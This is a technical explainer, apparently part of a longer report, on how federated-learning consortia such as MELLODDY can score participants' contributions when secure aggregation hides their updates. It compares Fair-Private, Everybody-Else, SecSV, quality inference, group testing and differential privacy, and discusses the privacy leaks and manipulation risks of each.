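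False identities are an even bigger problem under KFCA than under the Shapley value. KFCA pays each identity for its agreement with others, so two identities with the same data earn at least twice as much as one unless the consortium caps the total. They earn even more when the server pairs them with each other. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* suggests deposits or restricted registration as safeguards and leaves tests against false identities to future work.

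## Can contributions be scored when individual updates are hidden?

Scoring participants from stored updates requires access to each update separately, but many consortia hide the updates because they can reveal what data a participant holds. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the updates. Participants can still test a few models themselves, and scores based on those tests rank the participants reasonably well, but the scores then depend on participants reporting their results honestly.

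### What a single update gives away

The basic attack is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) measures this risk for institutions that share summaries of their donors' immune cells. When the coordinator could see each institution's summary, the attack had an AUC of 0.906. This is the probability that the attack ranks a random donor from the training data above a random outsider, so guessing would give 0.5. With secure aggregation, the AUC fell to 0.609. Without it, the risk was greater for smaller institutions, with the AUC rising from 0.61 for those with 130 donors to 0.98 for those with 20.

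Secure aggregation hides the updates behind random masks that cancel out when the server adds them up. Suppose A, B and C have one-parameter updates of 5, 3 and 1. A and B secretly agree on the number 40, A and C on −12, and B and C on 7. In each pair, the first participant adds the number and the second subtracts it. A sends 5 + 40 − 12 = 33, B sends 3 − 40 + 7 = −30, and C sends 1 + 12 − 7 = 6. These add up to 9, the correct total, but the server learns nothing about any single update from them.

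Retraining a model for every coalition still exposes individual updates. The sum for a coalition of one is that participant's update, and in a coalition of two, each member can subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's. Larger coalitions also leak information, because comparing models trained with and without a participant can show what that participant's data added.

### The MELLODDY consortium

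MELLODDY was a three-year project in which ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests. Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) puts its funding from the European Union and pharmaceutical companies at €18 million. The companies treated their data as trade secrets because a rival who learned that a company had tested a certain compound might guess that company's business strategy. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that membership inference on a single company's update was more than 90% accurate.

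Each of the ten companies kept its data in its own cloud account and trained the final layers of its model privately. The companies shared only masked updates to the common earlier layers. They also added a second mask that only they could remove, so the server couldn't read even the total. A company could still run a membership attack on the total, but it couldn't tell whose compound it had found as long as all ten took part in every round. If one company left, the change in the total could reveal its data. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups.

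They report no contribution scores or score-based payments. They note that secure aggregation makes contributions harder to measure and suggest that companies could calculate their own scores if cryptographic checks prevented dishonest reporting. The closest thing to a contribution measure was the default weighting of updates, which counted every data point equally and so gave companies with more data more influence.

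The companies' reward was a better model. The federated models were typically 4% better than a company's own at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% better at estimating the strength of an effect. The consortium's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that all ten companies benefited but the returns from additional data were levelling off. Leave-one-out scores would probably have been small, because data from nine companies may be nearly as useful as data from all ten.

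Computing exact Shapley values would also have been expensive and slow. The consortium spent $1.189 million on computing in its third year for 219 training runs, or about $5,400 each. At that price, 1,022 extra runs would cost $5.5 million, or perhaps half as much because the average coalition has only five members. A run took between one and a half and eleven days, so even at the fastest speed, the consortium's two parallel platforms would have needed about two years. The companies would also have had to agree on a utility function, although their prediction tasks hardly overlapped.

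Rewarding data contributors with access to models remains common in the industry. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which lets other companies use some of Lilly's models if Lilly can train the models on their data. This arrangement needs no individual scores, but it gives no extra reward to a company with unusually valuable data.

### Which models can still be tested

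Let $w$ be the global model at the start of a round and $x_i$ participant $i$'s update multiplied by its weight in the average. The new model is $w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_i x_i$. Ordinary secure aggregation hides each $x_i$ but leaves $w$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ visible.

| Who | Model | Coalition it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Server and all participants | $w$ | Nobody |
| Server and all participants | $w_{\text{new}}$ | Everyone |
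| Participant $i$ only | $w + x_i$ | $i$ alone |
| Participant $i$ only | $w_{\text{new}} - x_i$ | Everyone except $i$ |

Each participant can therefore test four coalitions. Ten participants can together test 22 of the 1,024 possible coalitions. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues designed two scores that use only the models from these coalitions.

The first, Fair-Private, averages what a participant adds when it joins first and when it joins last:

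$$\alpha_i = \frac{\big(v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\big) + \big(v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\big)}{2}.$$

The server then rescales these averages to add up to the full group's utility, which gives $v(N)\,\alpha_i / \sum_j \alpha_j$. In the three-party example, A adds 50 points if it joins first and 10 if it joins last, so its average is 30. B's average is also 30, and C's is 25. These add up to 85, and rescaling them to 100 gives scores of 35.3, 35.3 and 29.4, compared with Shapley values of 35, 35 and 30.

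The scores would equal the Shapley values in this case if the server divided the missing 15 points equally instead of rescaling. A and B would get 35 and C would get 30. This works for any three participants because their tests together cover all eight coalitions, and each participant's Shapley value exceeds its $\alpha_i$ by the same amount.

In larger groups, equal top-ups are only an approximation and can give points to a participant who contributed nothing. Fair-Private avoids this by rescaling, so it satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, but not additivity. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues claim that no score compatible with secure aggregation can be additive and efficient. Equal top-ups are a counterexample, so the claim needs further conditions, such as the null-player axiom and at least four participants.

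A bigger problem is that participants evaluate themselves. If A reported an average of 60 instead of 30, its share would rise from 35% to 52%, and the server couldn't repeat the test because it doesn't have A's model. Participants also need a copy of the test set, which makes it easier to tailor their updates to it, as in the self-promotion attack described earlier.

### Letting the others decide

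The second score, Everybody-Else, is meant to remove the incentive to exaggerate. Participant $j$ reports how much the others add to its own model and how much they achieve without it:

$$r_j = \big(v(N) - v(\{j\})\big) + \big(v(N \setminus \{j\}) - v(\emptyset)\big).$$

A participant's score is the sum of everyone else's reports, rescaled so that all the scores add up to $v(N)$. This simplifies to

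$$\text{EE}_i = \frac{v(N)}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\right).$$

In the three-party example, A and B each report 140 and C reports 150, so the scores are 33.7, 33.7 and 32.6. The order is right, but the scores are almost equal.

An example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues shows the drawback more clearly. Participant B's data are worth 1, C's are worth 2, and A's are worth nothing in any coalition.

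| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair-Private | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

A gets a quarter of the total for useless data. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a small drawback, because real free riders can send noise instead of an update that does nothing. But the drawback grows with the size of the group. When contributions add up, as they do here, Everybody-Else makes the differences between participants $(n-1)^2$ times smaller than they should be. With ten participants, the differences are 81 times too small, and a useless participant would get 9.9% of the money. That is almost the same as an equal split of 10% each, which would be simpler and impossible to manipulate.

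Everybody-Else can still be manipulated, because a participant's own report appears in the denominator. If A reported zero instead of 140, its score would rise from 33.7 to 50. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues recognise that participants can lower other people's scores by reporting less, and they suggest filtering out unusual reports or using medians. They overlook that lowering the others' scores raises one's own when the total is fixed. The possible gain is smaller in large groups. With ten participants, reporting zero can't raise anyone's share above 11.1%. Without the rescaling, a participant's score wouldn't depend on its own report, but the scores would no longer add up to the sum the consortium wants to divide.

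In an earlier version by Pejó and Jaramillo Velez, each participant judges the others using its own test data. This could suit companies with no tasks in common, like those in MELLODDY. But the server would add up results from different tests, so a participant whose test results change more when the model improves would have more influence on everyone else's scores.

### How well the scores preserve the ranking

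Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also compared both new scores with retrained Shapley values in their experiment with nine non-IID participants. They calculated the new scores from the tenth round alone. The table shows each score's Spearman rank correlation with the retrained values.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.741 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
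| Brain scans | 0.517 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| Tissue samples | 0.749 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.483 | 0.831 | 0.841 |

These are good results for methods that use so little information, although multi-round scores, which need the individual updates, did better on every dataset. Swapping two participants who are three places apart in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.85. That is accurate enough to decide whose data to inspect, but a participant who loses three places might well dispute a payment based on the ranking.

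The correlation weakens as the group grows because the participants' tests cover a smaller fraction of the coalitions. The correlation with multi-round scores fell from 0.94–0.98 with six participants to 0.84–0.87 with fifteen. For leave-one-out, it fell further, from 0.74–0.93 to 0.43–0.68. The new scores were also less accurate in early rounds and when participants' data was more similar.

The results for Everybody-Else are somewhat puzzling. By the published formulas, $r_i$ equals twice the group's improvement minus $2\alpha_i$, so both new scores should rank participants identically whenever the group's improvement and the denominators are positive. After the usual adjustment, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the mean, the two sets of scores should be equal. Yet the reported error on brain scans is 0.205 for Fair-Private and 0.775 for Everybody-Else. Either the scores came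 from different runs or the software doesn't follow the formulas. The adjustment also hides how close together the Everybody-Else scores are, which matters most for payments.

### Calculating Shapley values under encryption

Servers can calculate per-round Shapley values without seeing any updates, given enough computing time. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) presents a protocol, SecSV, that uses two servers.

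1. Each participant encrypts its model with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. It splits its test data into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server.
2. The servers combine the encrypted models into one for each coalition.
3. To test a model, each server applies the first layer to its share of the data, and the main server adds the results. A participant decrypts the sum, applies the layer's non-linear function and splits the result into new shares. They repeat this for every layer.
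4. The servers compare the predictions with the correct labels and count the matches.

SecSV still has to test every coalition's model. For a small network on handwritten digits, the calculation took almost 11 hours, about 40 times as long as without protection. A version with only one server took 76 hours. Zheng and colleagues reduced SecSV's time to about three hours by skipping test examples that the models of two smaller coalitions had both classified correctly. They prove that a linear model combining the two also gets these examples right, and the added error was small for their neural networks. Larger networks would take much longer.

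The protocol also relies on nobody colluding. All participants share the same decryption key, so a server that colluded with just one of them could read everyone's models. The basic guarantees require at least four participants who follow the protocol. A consortium of four to six companies with a small model could probably run SecSV, but it would need two independent server operators whom every member trusts.

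### Learning from who took part

If the server selects different participants in each round, it can learn something about them from their combined updates alone. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, score participants using three rules. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its participants each gain a point and the previous round's participants each lose one. If a round makes the model worse, its participants each lose a point.

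Suppose A and B raise accuracy by three percentage points in one round, and A and C raise it by five in the next. C's score goes up by one, B's goes down by one, and A's stays the same. A single comparison like this is mostly luck, but the luck should average out over many rounds.

In the experiments, the participants had IID images with 0% to 100% of the labels random. After 100 rounds, the scores correlated positively with label quality in all twelve settings, though less strongly in larger groups. Leave-one-out did better, but it needs the individual updates. Free riders who sent zeros were harder to detect. When one of 25 participants was a free rider, its score did not differ from the honest participants' average in one of the four settings.

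The researchers call this leak "a bug, rather than a feature". The simplest fix is for everyone to take part in every round, as MELLODDY's companies did, but then the original method can't be used to score them.

### Adding up smaller groups

FedGT allows a similar comparison when everyone takes part. The server divides the participants into overlapping groups, and each group runs secure aggregation separately. If every group that includes participant 4 has a poor model, participant 4 is the likely cause. FedGT was designed to find attackers, but *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) also tested it for scoring. It applied the Quality Inference rules to FedGT's groups, comparing the groups within each round and between neighbouring rounds.

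The 15 participants had different amounts of label noise, and the server tested groups in nearly all 20 rounds. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the noise levels.

| Data | Quality Inference with groups | FedGT | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.944 | 0.761 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.606 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 0.675 | 0.299 | 0.582 |

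Quality Inference with groups did better than leave-one-out on non-IID data, without access to individual updates. But label noise is only one factor in a participant's contribution, and the experiment didn't test whether a participant with clean, rare data would score well.

Smaller groups also give less privacy. In an example by Xhemrishi and colleagues, five participants form the groups {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. No combination of these three sums reveals a single update. But if the server also learned the sum for all five, it could subtract the first group's sum to get the total for participants 2 and 5, then subtract that from the second group's sum to get participant 4's update. Repeated tests are also risky because participants' models hardly change between rounds late in training, so the server might combine sums from different rounds. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave the design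 of safe groups for this case to future work.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record or participant can affect what others see. Participants usually add random noise to their updates to do this. Oldenhof and colleagues rejected differential privacy for MELLODDY because it reduced accuracy too much.

Protecting whole participants conflicts directly with scoring. With a strict privacy parameter of 0.1, replacing a participant's entire dataset could change the probability of any result by at most about 10%. A server that saw only such results could hardly distinguish a careful hospital from one with random labels. Protecting individual records is more compatible with scoring, because results can still reflect a hospital's overall data quality without revealing any single patient's record.

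| Method | Extra work | What the consortium has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-Private | Two tests per participant and round | Participants report their own results |
| Everybody-Else | Two tests per participant and round | Nearly equal pay in larger groups |
| SecSV | Encrypted tests of all coalitions | Two servers that don't collude |
| Quality Inference | One test per round | Some participants sit out each round |
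| Group testing | One aggregation and test per group | The server sees sums for smaller groups |
| Differential privacy | Very little | A less accurate model and noisier scores |

For a small consortium that already uses secure aggregation, Fair-Private seems the best place to start if an auditor or a cryptographic proof can verify the reported results. With three members, those results also give exact per-round Shapley values.

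### Do the scores themselves leak?

Even a perfectly protected calculation produces a score, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge contains information about private models and test data. High scores could show an attacker which participants are most vulnerable. In 2025, El Mestari, Zuziak and colleagues tested this in *Can Contributing More Put You at a Higher Leakage Risk?*, with five or eight participants on four image datasets. They recorded each participant's Shapley value and the success of a membership attack in every round, then calculated the correlation between the two.

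The correlation was statistically significant in 45 of 78 tests, and in 62 of 78 when some participants used differential privacy. Some correlations were strongly positive and others strongly negative. El Mestari and colleagues had decided to accept a relationship only if at least 95% of the tests were significant, so they concluded that there was no consistent link and that contribution scores don't substantially increase the risk.

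This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. If there were no relationship and the tests were reliable, only about four of the 78 should have been significant. But the tests probably weren't reliable, because both quantities drift during training, and two drifting series often correlate by coincidence. So the results neither establish a link nor rule one out. The CIFAR-10 results are also identical with and without differential privacy, which must be a copying error.

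The study also compares different rounds for the same participant, but a consortium needs to know whether participants with higher scores are at greater risk. The attacker saw only the models' predictions, whereas a server that calculates per-round Shapley values usually sees the updates as well. The researchers measured success by the share of training records that the attack identified and did not count false alarms, so an attack that labels every record as training data would get a perfect result.

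Shapley values can also reveal whose data overlap. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* notes that MELLODDY's companies considered even the similarity between their compounds to be sensitive. In the three-party example, B and C have Shapley values of 65 and 25 before A joins. When A joins, B's value falls to 35 and C's rises to 30. Anyone who sees both sets of scores can guess that A's data resemble B's and complement C's. Telling each participant only its own score would hide part of this, but B would still see its score nearly halve when A joined.
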